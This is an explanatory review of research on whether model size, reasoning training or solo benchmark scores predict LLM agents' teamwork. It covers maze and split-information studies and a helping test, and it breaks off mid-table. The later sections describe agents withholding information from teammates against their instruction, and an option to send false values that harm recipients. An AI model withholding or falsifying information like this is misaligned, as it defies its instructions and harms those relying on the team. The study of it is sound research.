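# Do model size, reasoning training or solo benchmark scores predict how well AI models cooperate?

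## What does it mean to predict how well AI models cooperate?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which are given a goal and then exchange messages and call software tools until they finish the task. A growing share of this work involves several agents. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that send each question to one of several models, have models debate and revise their answers, or rank and merge competing answers. A model's value in such a system depends on how much better the group does with it than without it.

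Most tests still evaluate one model at a time. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed popular leaderboards in April 2026 and found that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) concern multi-agent systems. One was Vending-Bench, which tests whether an agent stays coherent over a long task. The other was a group of knowledge tests on finance, so the count of two is, if anything, generous. In November 2026, *AI Model Evaluations*, a list of about forty tests from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, still contained no description of a team of AI agents. The closest test was a simulated support call in which an agent and a customer both have to act, and the company had already marked it as legacy.

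Anyone who puts together a team of models therefore has to go by facts about each model on its own. Three are easy to find: its size, whether its developer trained it to reason at length, and its scores on tests it takes alone.

### Size, reasoning training and solo scores

Model size is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers publish it for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Partly for this reason, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) compared 41 open-weight models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. Companies do not disclose the size of closed models, so studies use the product tier (full, mini, nano) as a rough stand-in. Tiers probably rank one company's models correctly by size, but they are of very little use for comparing sizes across companies.

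Size is also only a rough guide to a model's strength. The programmer Simon Willison noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a composite index and was one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Training methods improve from one generation to the next, so models of the same size can differ in strength. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen models of roughly 8 billion parameters and found that accuracy on solo tests rose from 0.23 in Qwen-1 to 0.64 in Qwen-3.

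A reasoning model is one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) on problems with checkable solutions. Chain-of-thought prompting is different because the user asks a model to think step by step without changing the model. The distinction between reasoning and ordinary models has become less clear because many recent models let the user turn reasoning up, down or off. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, ran Gemini 3 Flash once with medium reasoning and once without. Labels can also be misleading, as when Kumar and colleagues list gpt-oss-20b as an ordinary instruction-following model, although OpenAI released it as a reasoning model.

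A solo score is a result on a test that a model takes alone. Six of them recur in research on cooperation:

- MATH-500 measures competition mathematics, with 500 problems from fields such as algebra, geometry and number theory.
- MMLU-Pro measures broad academic knowledge and reasoning, with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects and ten options for each question.
- GPQA measures graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. On its hardest 198 questions, GPQA Diamond, experts with doctorates reach 65% and skilled non-experts with web access 34%.
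- IFEval measures obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from about 500 prompts.
- Chatbot Arena Elo measures which answers people prefer when they compare two models blind.
- A composite capability index merges many tests into one number meant to stand for general ability.

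*Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a public website, now called Arena, that rates models from visitors' votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. Because the ratings come from these votes, they reflect visitors' taste as well as the models' competence. They use the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64% in a direct comparison.

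Composite indices differ in the tests they include and how they weight them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks and gives a model more credit for doing well on the harder ones. An index's contents also change over time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) used version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis index to measure ability apart from teamwork. Version 5.0.1 does not include MATH-500, MMLU-Pro or GPQA.

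Any claim that solo scores do or do not predict cooperation has to specify the score, because the stronger model on one test can be the weaker one on another. Kumar and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro scores correlated at 0.87 across their models, and dropped GPQA as redundant. Other pairs of tests rank models very differently. Among the same models, Gemma 3 4B scored 90.2 on IFEval and 30.8 on GPQA Diamond, while gpt-oss-20b scored 30.1 and 71.5.

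### Four outcomes under one name

The simplest measure of cooperation is the team score, the result that a group of agents reaches together on a shared task. If the group consists of copies of one model (self-pairing), the score describes how well that model works with itself. A mixed team's score applies only to that combination of models, and it doesn't show how much each member contributed.

The collaboration gap compares a team score with a solo score. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, coined the term in a maze study where two copies of a model each see about half of the map. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the idea to any task whose information an experimenter can split so that neither half is enough by itself. For one model on one task,

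gap = (score alone with all the information) − (score of two copies with half the information each).

Sun and colleagues average each score over 50 runs. They let the solo model revise its answer once, because a pair has many turns to notice a mistake. They also report the gap as a share of the solo score, and for a mixed pair they use the stronger member's solo score. A negative gap means the pair did better than the single model.

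The choice between these two outcomes can reverse a ranking. Take two invented models:

| Model | Score alone | Score in a self-pair | Gap | Gap as share of solo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 32% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 8% |

A is the better choice for getting a task done with divided information, because its team score is 0.65 and B's is 0.55. B has the smaller gap, so it loses less by having to coordinate. From the same four scores, one study could correctly report that the stronger solo model makes the stronger team, and another that the stronger solo model cooperates worse.

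The gap is also biased in favor of models that score low alone. A score cannot fall below zero, so a model that scores 0.10 alone can never show a gap above 0.10, however badly it communicates. For this reason, Sun and colleagues use only tasks on which a single agent should score close to the maximum. Model B, which scores 0.60 alone, would not meet that standard, and its gap might be small only because its score had less room to fall.

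Marginal contribution asks what one particular member adds to a mixed team. Feng and colleagues run the full team, remove one model, run the rest again and take the difference:

contribution of model i = (score of the full team) − (score of the team without i).

A positive number means that the model helped, a number near zero means that it was redundant, and a negative number means that the others did better without it. The method is a shortcut for the Shapley value, a standard measure from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value is the average change in the team's score when the model joins, taken over every order in which the team could be assembled one model at a time. With eight models, calculating it requires results for 256 possible teams, compared with nine for the shortcut.

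Feng and colleagues report that the shortcut and the Shapley value track each other closely in their data, but they can differ. Suppose two models are perfect substitutes and either alone would raise the team's score from 0 to 1. Removing one of them changes nothing, so the shortcut gives each a contribution of zero, while the Shapley value gives each one half. The shortcut can therefore make a strong model look worthless when the team includes a similar one. A model's marginal contribution depends on which models it is teamed with.

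### When interests conflict

The three outcomes so far assume that everyone wants the same result. The fourth is the choice to cooperate when interests conflict, and here the measure is usually how often a model picks the cooperative action in a game. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use (player 1's points first), the game looks like this:

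| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for player 2. But if both defect, each gets one point, when they could have had two by cooperating. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by not cooperating although all are better off if all cooperate.

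A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The only one in this game is mutual defection, where a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. A Pareto optimum is an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection is not a Pareto optimum, because moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 helps both players. Mutual cooperation is one. The outcomes where only one player defects are also Pareto optima, because any change would leave the defector worse off, so a Pareto optimum can be unfair.

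A Nash equilibrium isn't always bad for the group. In the weakest-link game, which Kumar and colleagues gave their models, every player picks an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. If all choose 10, each earns 10 and nobody gains by lowering their effort, so full effort is both a Nash equilibrium and a Pareto optimum. All choosing 0 is also an equilibrium. A player may choose low effort in this game because they doubt that others will choose high effort, even though they have no temptation to exploit them. Studies that average a model's behaviour over several games into one cooperative profile combine games like this with games where players are tempted to exploit each other.

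### Ability and willingness

A model may do poorly on any of these measures because it lacks the abilities cooperation requires, such as asking for missing facts, keeping track of a partner's answers and handing in work on time. Or it may be able to help but unwilling, where "unwilling" describes its behaviour and implies nothing about motives.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) introduces a test that separates withholding from a lack of competence. Ten copies of a model each need pieces of information that other copies hold, and a copy loses nothing by sending a piece. In one version, software issues all the requests and the model only has to respond, so a shortfall suggests withholding. In another, software answers every request truthfully and the model only has to ask and to submit finished tasks, so a shortfall suggests a lack of competence. The separation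 is not perfect, because a model might overlook some of the automatic requests, and Yadav and colleagues allow that a model may fail to send information without having decided to withhold it.

An agent in the simulation earns nothing by withholding information from its teammates, so self-interest cannot explain the behaviour. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where a player earns an extra point by defecting.

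The instruction given to the models matters just as much. Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system, so an agent that withholds information breaks its instruction. Models that defect in *CoopEval* are following theirs, because Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. A high rate of defection there is therefore no evidence that a model would fail to cooperate with a team it was told to help.

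The four outcomes depend on ability and willingness to different degrees. Two copies that share a maze and a goal have no reason to hold anything back, so their gap mostly reflects ability. Choosing between two buttons in a single round takes little skill, so the result mostly reflects how the model responds to its instruction. Team scores and marginal contributions can reflect either. The same predictor might therefore go with better results on one outcome and worse results on another. For example, long reasoning could plausibly help a model keep track of its partner's half of a map, but also help it work out that defecting benefits it.

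### What counts as prediction

In the weakest sense, one measure predicts another if the two are correlated. Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the points on a chart of, say, solo score against team score lie close to a rising straight line. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same calculation to the models' ranks, so it measures how closely their order on one measure matches their order on the other. A buyer choosing between models often needs only their rank order.

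Either number depends heavily on how many models a study includes. Yadav and colleagues report r = 0.16 between Arena Elo and team output across eight models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Elo was a poor guide to those eight models, but it may not be one in general. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, have so many combinations of model, task and method that a rank correlation of 0.10 in one group is statistically significant, even though it would be almost useless for choosing a model. The range of models matters too. A score that separates weak models from strong ones may fail to order the top five because they are so close together.

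A more demanding sense asks whether a predictor still matters once others are held fixed. The usual tool is a regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

outcome = a + b₁ · log₁₀(size) + b₂ · (reasoning model: 1 or 0) + b₃ · (solo score) + error

b₁ is the expected difference in the outcome between two models with matching reasoning and solo score when one is ten times as large as the other. b₂ is the expected difference between a reasoning model and an ordinary one of the same size and solo score. Kumar and colleagues' regressions on their 41 models follow this pattern, with more variables.

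Such matched models are scarce. Larger models tend to score higher. In the data of Kumar and colleagues, Gemma 3 scores 43.4 on MATH-500 with 1 billion parameters and 83.8 with 27 billion. Reasoning also raises scores, and Qwen3-8B goes from 39.3 to 62.0 on GPQA Diamond in thinking mode. Reasoning overlaps with size and age too. None of the five models below 4 billion parameters in that set is labeled "thinking", while all five from the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families are. If those five cooperated better, the cause could be their reasoning, their recency or something else in how Alibaba trained them. The cleanest comparison is between the same model with reasoning on and off, which open weights make possible.

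Holding solo scores fixed also changes what a regression measures. If reasoning training improves teamwork only by making each member better at the task, a regression that compares models with equal solo scores would find no effect of reasoning training, even though a team manager who switched to reasoning models would see better results. The manager needs the total effect, while a researcher who wants to know whether cooperation is a separate skill needs the association that remains after controlling for ability. Even that association may not be causal, because some unmeasured strength could drive both the predictor and the outcome, so Kumar and colleagues call their findings predictive associations.

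Running more simulated games with the same models gives more precise results for those models but adds no new sizes to compare. Kumar and colleagues analysed 89,475 games, but for questions about size or reasoning their sample is 41 models. These come from only 12 families, and models in the same family often share training data and methods. Other studies tested fewer models, with 32 in the maze experiments, 11 in Sun and colleagues, 8 in Yadav and colleagues and 6 in Tewolde and colleagues.

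## Do larger and reasoning models do better when each agent holds half the information?

When two agents share a goal and each holds half of the facts, a low score mostly points to a lack of ability, either at solving the puzzle or at talking about it. Davidson and colleagues designed their maze study to separate the two. The study covers 32 models from ten companies, so it is also useful for checking whether size or reasoning has an effect.

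### How the maze test works

Each maze is a six-by-six grid printed as text, with symbols for the start, the goal, open path and wall. About 30% of the cells are walls, and the shortest route averages seven to nine steps. A program makes two copies of the maze and replaces about half the cells in each with question marks, but every cell remains visible in at least one copy.

Each agent can see only its own copy, the rules and the conversation so far. The pair moves one step at a time, and both agents must agree to a step before it counts. Stepping into a wall ends the game. The agents have 50 turns to reach the goal and write a set phrase that ends the conversation.

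Apart from that phrase, the rules don't specify how the agents should talk, so the agents have to work out how to name a cell, who proposes the next step and what to do when they disagree. The prompt tells them that they will need to share information, and that they should hurry because the game is timed and goes on a leaderboard. A model working alone is also told to hurry, but this may hurt pairs more, because they need extra messages to check that they understand each other.

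Free conversation makes grading harder. Another model, gpt-4.1, reads the transcript and lists the steps the agents agreed on. A program then interprets the list under many coordinate conventions, such as counting rows from the top or from the bottom, and keeps the interpretation that gives the pair the best result. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 and gemini-2.5-flash grade a sample of the paired runs. The three graders' agreement on whether a pair had succeeded was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

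The main measure gives partial credit:

weighted outcome = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance to the goal from the pair's last valid position. If the shortest route is eight steps and the pair gets stuck two steps from the goal, the outcome is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. If the pair ends ten steps from the goal on the same task, the outcome is −0.25.

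Every model attempts 100 maze runs in each of three settings: alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of itself, with each copy holding one half-map. The second setting is the control. A model that does well with the full map but poorly with both half-maps has trouble combining partial information, even without a partner. If it handles both half-maps well alone but fails in a pair, the conversation caused the failure.

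### Which models did well in pairs

Half of the models solved nearly every maze when they worked alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they got the same information as two half-maps. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than they had alone. Long conversations don't explain the drop, since most ended within 20 to 40 short messages and few failures came from running out of turns.

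Davidson and colleagues conclude that larger models and "thinking" models tend to do better in pairs, with exceptions. Performance here means the team score when a model is paired with a copy of itself. The table shows some of their results. The reasoning column is our addition, based on how companies released the models. Davidson and colleagues list which models are distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) but not which ones reason.

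| Model | Reasoning model | Distilled | Weighted outcome in a self-pair | Mazes solved in a self-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | yes | no | 0.99 | 97% |
| grok-4 | yes | no | 0.92 | 84% |
| grok-3-mini | yes | reportedly not | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | yes | no | 0.88 | 66% |
| gpt-5-mini | yes | yes | 0.86 | 67% |
| gemini-2.5-pro | yes | no | 0.84 | 74% |
| gpt-4.1 | no | no | 0.55 | 23% |
| grok-3 | no | no | 0.41 | 13% |
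| gpt-4.1-mini | no | yes | 0.39 | 1% |
| gpt-5-nano | yes | yes | 0.38 | 5% |

The weaker models look quite different in the last two columns. Pairs of gpt-4.1-mini had a weighted outcome of 0.39 but finished only about one maze in a hundred, because they usually covered part of the route and then went wrong. When a partial answer is worthless, the difference between strong and weak models is much larger than the weighted outcome suggests.

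Within a company, larger models, or at least those in higher product tiers, usually score higher. Google's three Gemini 2.5 models score 0.84, 0.76 and 0.36 from the largest tier to the smallest. Anthropic's Claude models score 0.85 (Opus 4.1), 0.48 (Sonnet 4) and 0.41 (Haiku 3.5), and Cohere's three Command models score 0.38, 0.20 and 0.16. Scores in OpenAI's gpt-5 and gpt-4.1 lines also fall with each step down in tier. The only exception among these lines is xAI's, where grok-3-mini scores more than twice as high as grok-3.

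Problems with the test exaggerate some of these differences. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up and explored the maze separately. The rules did not clearly forbid this, but the grading program counted it as a failure. Cohere's models tended to write the closing phrase before reaching the goal, so Davidson and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound. Even gpt-5's few failures were grading errors, because the program did not recognise the coordinate notation its pairs used.

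### The exceptions to the size order

Davidson and colleagues name two exceptions to the trend, grok-3 and Moonshot AI's kimi-k2, which both do worse than the smaller grok-3-mini. Whether these results are also evidence against a benefit from reasoning depends on which of the three models reasoned.

Of grok-3-mini, grok-3 and Kimi K2, probably only grok-3-mini reasoned before answering. xAI announced reasoning modes for both Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini, but the grok-3 it then offered to outside developers answered without reasoning. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 as a non-reasoning model in July 2025 and didn't release a separate thinking version until November, the month the maze study first appeared. If the names in the study refer to these standard versions, the two exceptions to the size order still fit the reasoning order, because a small model that reasoned did better than two large models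 that did not.

The reasoning model o3 also outscores gpt-4.1, 0.88 to 0.55. OpenAI released both in the same week of April 2025, so they differ little in age. In both comparisons, though, the models may differ in many ways besides reasoning.

The reasoning model gpt-5-nano is also a clear exception to the pattern of reasoning models outscoring ordinary ones. It scores 0.38, well below the ordinary gpt-4.1 and about level with gpt-4.1-mini. Claude Opus 4.1 might be an exception in the opposite direction. Its extended reasoning can be switched on or off, and the study does not record the setting. If it was off, an ordinary model did about as well in pairs as the reasoning models gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-pro. On these results, reasoning training seems to help a great deal, but not enough for the smallest models.

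### Does distillation make models worse partners?

Developers often make small models by distillation, which trains them to reproduce the outputs of a larger model. Davidson and colleagues observe that distilled models seem to lose the most when they have to collaborate, and point to the drops from gpt-5 (0.99) to gpt-5-nano (0.38) and from gemini-2.5-pro (0.84) to gemini-2.5-flash-lite (0.36). They suggest that current distillation methods may remove more than rare knowledge.

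This would matter to anyone who builds teams of cheap models, but the effect of distillation can't be separated from that of size in these data, since a distilled model is nearly always smaller than its parent. The middle tiers also provide evidence against a large effect of distillation itself. gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash are listed as distilled, yet they score only 0.13 and 0.08 below their parents. Both do better in pairs than gpt-4.1 and grok-3, which are not distilled.

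grok-3-mini is the most interesting case, because it is a small reasoning model that xAI reportedly built for its size rather than distilled. It scores 0.90, against 0.38 for the distilled gpt-5-nano. But gpt-5-nano may simply be much smaller. Claude Haiku 3.5, which is probably not distilled either, scores only 0.41. A proper test would train two models of the same size, one by distillation and one without it, and compare them in pairs.

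### When two agents use the same numbers for different cells

Grounding means establishing in conversation that both parties mean the same thing by the same words. In the maze, the most basic thing to ground is how to name a cell, and two copies of grok-3 failed to do this. The first agent to speak named cells by row and then column without stating the order, and the other read the numbers as column and then row. The opening didn't expose the mismatch because the coordinates of the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), each refer to the same cell in either order.

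The mismatch caused a problem as soon as they discussed the first step. The first agent described (1,2) as open, which was correct for row 1, column 2. The other agent looked up column 1, row 2, where its map showed a wall. The first agent had also wrongly described (2,1) as open, although its own map hid that cell. The grading program can try many conventions, but it applies each one to the whole conversation, so it cannot correct for two agents using different conventions.

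Opening messages show how models avoid this kind of failure or make it more likely. In one run, o3 began by stating that its map had rows and columns numbered 0 to 5, explained each symbol and wrote out all six rows. It gave the coordinates of the start and the goal, proposed moving down to (1,0), and asked its partner to confirm that the cell was open and to fill in the unknown cells nearby. gpt-4.1-mini began by explaining the symbols, but proposed no coordinate system and did not clearly identify its starting position. Both models can solve the mazes alone, but when each was paired with a copy of itself, o3 solved 66% and gpt-4.1-mini solved 1%.

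Many of the smaller models never shared their maps. They moved one cell at a time, asked for information as they needed it, and often gave directions such as "down" instead of coordinates. Each direction depends on the pair's current position, so one misunderstanding makes every later message harder to interpret.

Davidson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between grounding and the weighted outcome across 53 combinations of models, some of them mixed pairs, with 50 runs each. They scored grounding from 0 to 1, using two language models to annotate the conversations. Each agent earned one point for agreeing on the start and goal, one for sharing its map and one for trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned two more points if it merged the maps at the beginning, or one if it did so gradually. The grounding score is the total divided by eight, the maximum.

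Part of the reason seems to be that a pair can plan ahead usefully only once at least one agent knows the whole maze. If they haven't exchanged maps, they are guessing at the route. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, and pairs that went step by step averaged 0.47. In a regression, planning ahead made no measurable difference when the grounding score was 0, but was associated with an outcome about 0.24 higher when the grounding score was 1.

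These figures are associations, and a stronger model might both ground more carefully and find better routes. Davidson and colleagues try to control for strength by sorting models into strong, medium and weak, but they based the tiers on the results of the maze experiments themselves. grok-3-mini is therefore "strong" and grok-3 "medium". The tiers reasonably describe how the models performed, but we can't use them to judge whether strength measured some other way would predict good grounding. There is some experimental evidence that openings matter, because weaker models do much better when o3 writes their first message. But o3's careful openings don't mean it is helpful in general, as it does poorly in the test by Yadav and colleagues where a model loses nothing by helping.

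The 6×6 maze is too easy to measure much about the best models. On 8×8 and 10×10 grids, pairs of gpt-5 performed almost as well as on the smaller maze, while the other strong models tested at these sizes did considerably worse. A ranking based on small mazes can therefore miss differences among the best models that appear when the agents have more to tell each other.

### Other tasks, and where the points go

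Mazes are a harsh test of conversation because one misread coordinate can ruin the rest of the route. Sun and colleagues tested more broadly, giving 32 puzzles to 11 models from seven companies. Their "collaboration tax" is the collaboration gap defined earlier. They require that the agents can describe the same content in several ways. Otherwise an agent could paste its half into a message that both would read the same way, and its partner would have all the facts, just as a single agent would.

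The puzzles fall into three families. Spatial tasks include mazes, street maps with one-way roads and three-dimensional grids. In relational tasks, agents answer questions about networks, such as who is an ancestor of whom in a family tree when each agent sees only some of the parent–child links. In constraint tasks, they look for an arrangement that satisfies a set of rules, such as a meeting schedule when each agent knows the free hours of only half the participants. The table gives average scores across all 11 models.

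| Family | Alone, full information | Alone, two separate halves | Pair of copies | Gap | Share of gap due to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 | 85% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 | 86% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 | 80% |

The last column uses the same kind of control as the maze study. On spatial tasks, a single agent lost 0.049 when the information came in two halves, and a pair lost a further 0.273, or 85% of the total loss. For all 11 models, the loss from splitting the work between two agents was at least three times the loss from having to combine two halves. The models can mostly combine the halves when they have both, but they do much worse when they have to get one half from another agent.

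"Coordination" here covers everything that changes when a second agent joins, including unclear messages, unasked questions and stopping too soon, so the 80% to 86% of the gap attributed to it can't be assigned to one particular skill. The gap can also be negative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on constraint tasks, which can happen because a model working alone doesn't always make the best use of the information it has.

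The 50-exchange limit has little effect on these results. Only about 4% of paired runs reached it, and excluding them lowers the average gap from 28.1% to 27.4% of the solo score.

### Four ways in which the talk fails

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model write 700 descriptions of failed conversations. They grouped these by similarity into 16 themes and sorted the themes into four stages of a conversation.

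- **Grounding.** Every claim should come from something one of the agents can see. In a street-map task, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed several walls with the row and column swapped, so that a real wall at (3,1) became a false one at (1,3). Its partner's map showed no walls at all. The partner corrected other coordinates but left the list alone, and the false walls shaped the route.
- **Querying.** At least one agent should ask for a specific fact that it lacks. Two copies of gpt-4o-mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle for seven messages without asking each other anything, and got one of twelve answers right.
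- **Integration.** Before proposing an answer, an agent should write out what the two halves say together. In one maze, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on a single step and then ended the game, without ever having combined their maps.
- **Re-derivation.** The agent that receives an answer should work through it again before accepting it. In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote out a combined map, proposed a route through a cell that this map showed as a wall, and ended the game in the same message. Its partner had no chance to check the route.

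The newer model, which scores high when it works alone, made the same row-and-column mistake as grok-3 in the earlier study.

A language model then judged every paired run on the four stages. Four human experts also labelled 100 of the runs. They agreed only moderately on whether claims were grounded (0.40 on the chance-corrected scale) and better on the other stages. Two-thirds of the failed runs were missing at least two stages, and 13% were missing none. Integration was the best single predictor of the gap. But a partner has very little to check if no one has written down a combined map, and integration overlapped so heavily with re-derivation that the conversations alone cannot show which of the two matters.

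Sun and colleagues therefore tested adding four instructions to the prompt, one for each stage: name the source of every claim, ask a specific question in the second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before the partner may end the conversation. With all four, pairs recovered 38.3% of the gap, give or take 14 points. Recovery was highest on constraint tasks (about 53%) and lowest on spatial tasks (about 27%). The estimate for relational tasks, 41%, is so uncertain that the true figure could be close to zero.

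When one instruction was left out at a time, the pairs recovered only about 10% of the gap without the instruction to recompute, and 18% without the one to ask a question. Leaving out the instruction to write out the combined facts made almost no difference, with 36% of the gap still recovered, even though that stage had the strongest correlation with failure. This is possibly because an agent told to recompute an answer has to combine the facts anyway.

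The improvement did not come from more turns, which fell from an average of 18.2 to 15.9, although the total amount of text rose by over 40%. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the main analysis puts the rise in the pair's score at 0.079, while a comparison over 31 of the tasks shows a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, less than half as much. The starting score of 0.402 is well below the average of about 0.62 across all 11 models, which suggests that the experiment used weaker ones. Stronger models may already do most of what the four instructions ask.

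If a paragraph of instructions can recover more than a third of the gap, a model's score in a pair depends partly on the prompt, which makes the score harder to predict from the model alone. Two studies that tested the same models with different prompts could rank them differently, and each ranking could be correct for its own setup.

### Does the gap shrink as models become more capable?

Sun and colleagues report that the gap between solo and paired scores shrinks as capability rises, with no exceptions among the 11 models. The weakest models lose about half of their solo score when they work in pairs. Taken at face value, this pattern would be the best evidence so far that a general measure of capability predicts teamwork.

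But they did not measure capability separately. They sort the models by average gap and call this an order of capability. In any list sorted this way, the gap will fall steadily, whatever the models are like. The order does look plausible, with well-known strong models at one end. But testing the claim would require ranking the models by something else, such as an outside benchmark or a composite index, and then checking whether the gaps fall in the same order.

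Their regression has a similar weakness. It predicts the gap from features of the conversation, such as message length and how often the agents agree, and a separate adjustment for each model. Sun and colleagues interpret these adjustments as the effect of capability, but they only show that some models have larger gaps than others. When they left a model out and predicted its gaps from the rest, the regression still predicted which tasks would have larger gaps, but not how large the gaps would be. A buyer therefore cannot use it to estimate how much worse a new model will do in a pair.

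Over the 32 tasks, gpt-5 averages 0.994 alone and 0.932 in self-pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 0.945 alone and 0.869 in self-pairs. The gaps, calculated here from the published scores, are 0.062 and 0.076. The model with the higher solo score has the smaller gap, but the difference is slight and two models cannot establish a trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest of the 11 models, averages 0.802 in self-pairs, below both. gpt-4.1-nano, a model of the smallest tier, is at the low end with 0.352.

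The size of the gap also depends on whether it is divided by the solo score. gpt-4o-mini scores only 0.575 alone. If it lost 0.076 in a pair, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, its gap would be 13% of its solo score, compared with 8% for Claude. Dividing therefore lowers weak models in the ranking, while the undivided gap favours them.

Dividing the loss by the solo score probably does not explain the difference between the best and worst models. A model that scores 0.575 alone and loses half of that in a pair has lost about 0.29, around four times as much as gpt-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it would come last on either measure. Models in the middle of the list could easily change places depending on the measure. The order of the three task families is more reliable, because spatial tasks have the largest gap and constraint tasks the smallest on both measures.

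A more serious problem with low solo scores, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, is that a pair may fail at a puzzle neither agent could have solved alone. They flagged two tasks, a crossword and a path-drawing puzzle, as too hard for a single agent, but applied this standard only to tasks, not to individual models. A model that scores 0.575 alone is far from solving nearly everything, and the average solo score on spatial tasks is only 0.748. For the weaker models, the gap therefore reflects difficulty with both the puzzles and the partner, and these models make the trend look steep.

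In both of OpenAI's lines, pairs of the larger model were less likely to talk until they reached the limit of 50 exchanges, a measure that does not depend on the solo score. Pairs of gpt-5 never reached the limit, while pairs of gpt-5-nano did so in 5.2% of runs. The rates were 2.0% for gpt-4.1-mini and 9.2% for gpt-4.1-nano. Runs that reach the limit nearly always fail, with an average score of 0.242 compared with 0.644 for runs that end normally. Reasoning training again did not lift the smallest tier above a non-reasoning model one tier up, as gpt-5-nano reached the limit more than twice as often as gpt-4.1-mini.

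## Why do some stronger models fail when helping costs nothing?

In the maze, an agent that withholds its half of the map can't reach the goal either. Yadav and colleagues designed a test in which sending information benefits only the agent that receives it, so the result depends on willingness to help as well as ability.

### How the helping test works

Ten copies of one model act as employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information with names such as "Q4 sales data", and each agent starts with its own share of about ten. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces that the software picks at random from the 100. So at the start, an agent must get an average of 3.6 of the four from others.

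On its turn, an agent can request or send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times, without penalty. A public directory lists which agents hold which pieces. An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends.

Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it:

own revenue = $10,000 × tasks the agent submits

group revenue = sum of all ten agents' own revenue

The prompt tells every agent to maximise group revenue. Sending a piece can raise that revenue, but not the sender's own. Agents can also send a false value, which costs the recipient half of the task's revenue and the sender nothing. Yadav and colleagues count only truthful replies as help.

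The ceiling of about 200 tasks follows from the timing. An agent writes all its actions for a turn in one reply. On one turn, it requests the missing pieces for both tasks. The holders send them before its next turn, when it submits both tasks. It first sees the two replacement tasks on the turn after that, and the cycle starts again. Two tasks therefore take two rounds:

10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 rounds ÷ 2) = 200 tasks

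Scripted agents that followed this policy completed 204 tasks on average, which the study treats as 100%. The four tasks above 200 come from copies spreading through the group, so an agent sometimes already has what a new task requires.

The ceiling is the output of agents that help only when asked, and the rules would allow much more. If every agent sent all its pieces to everyone in the first round, each could submit two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds, for a total of 380 tasks across all agents. Using the lower ceiling doesn't affect the ranking of the models, but it makes their percentages higher than they would be against the true maximum.

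### Results for the eight models

The table shows averages over five runs per model. A task is "ready" when the agent holds all four pieces. The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because agents sometimes send pieces that nobody requested.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% |
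| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
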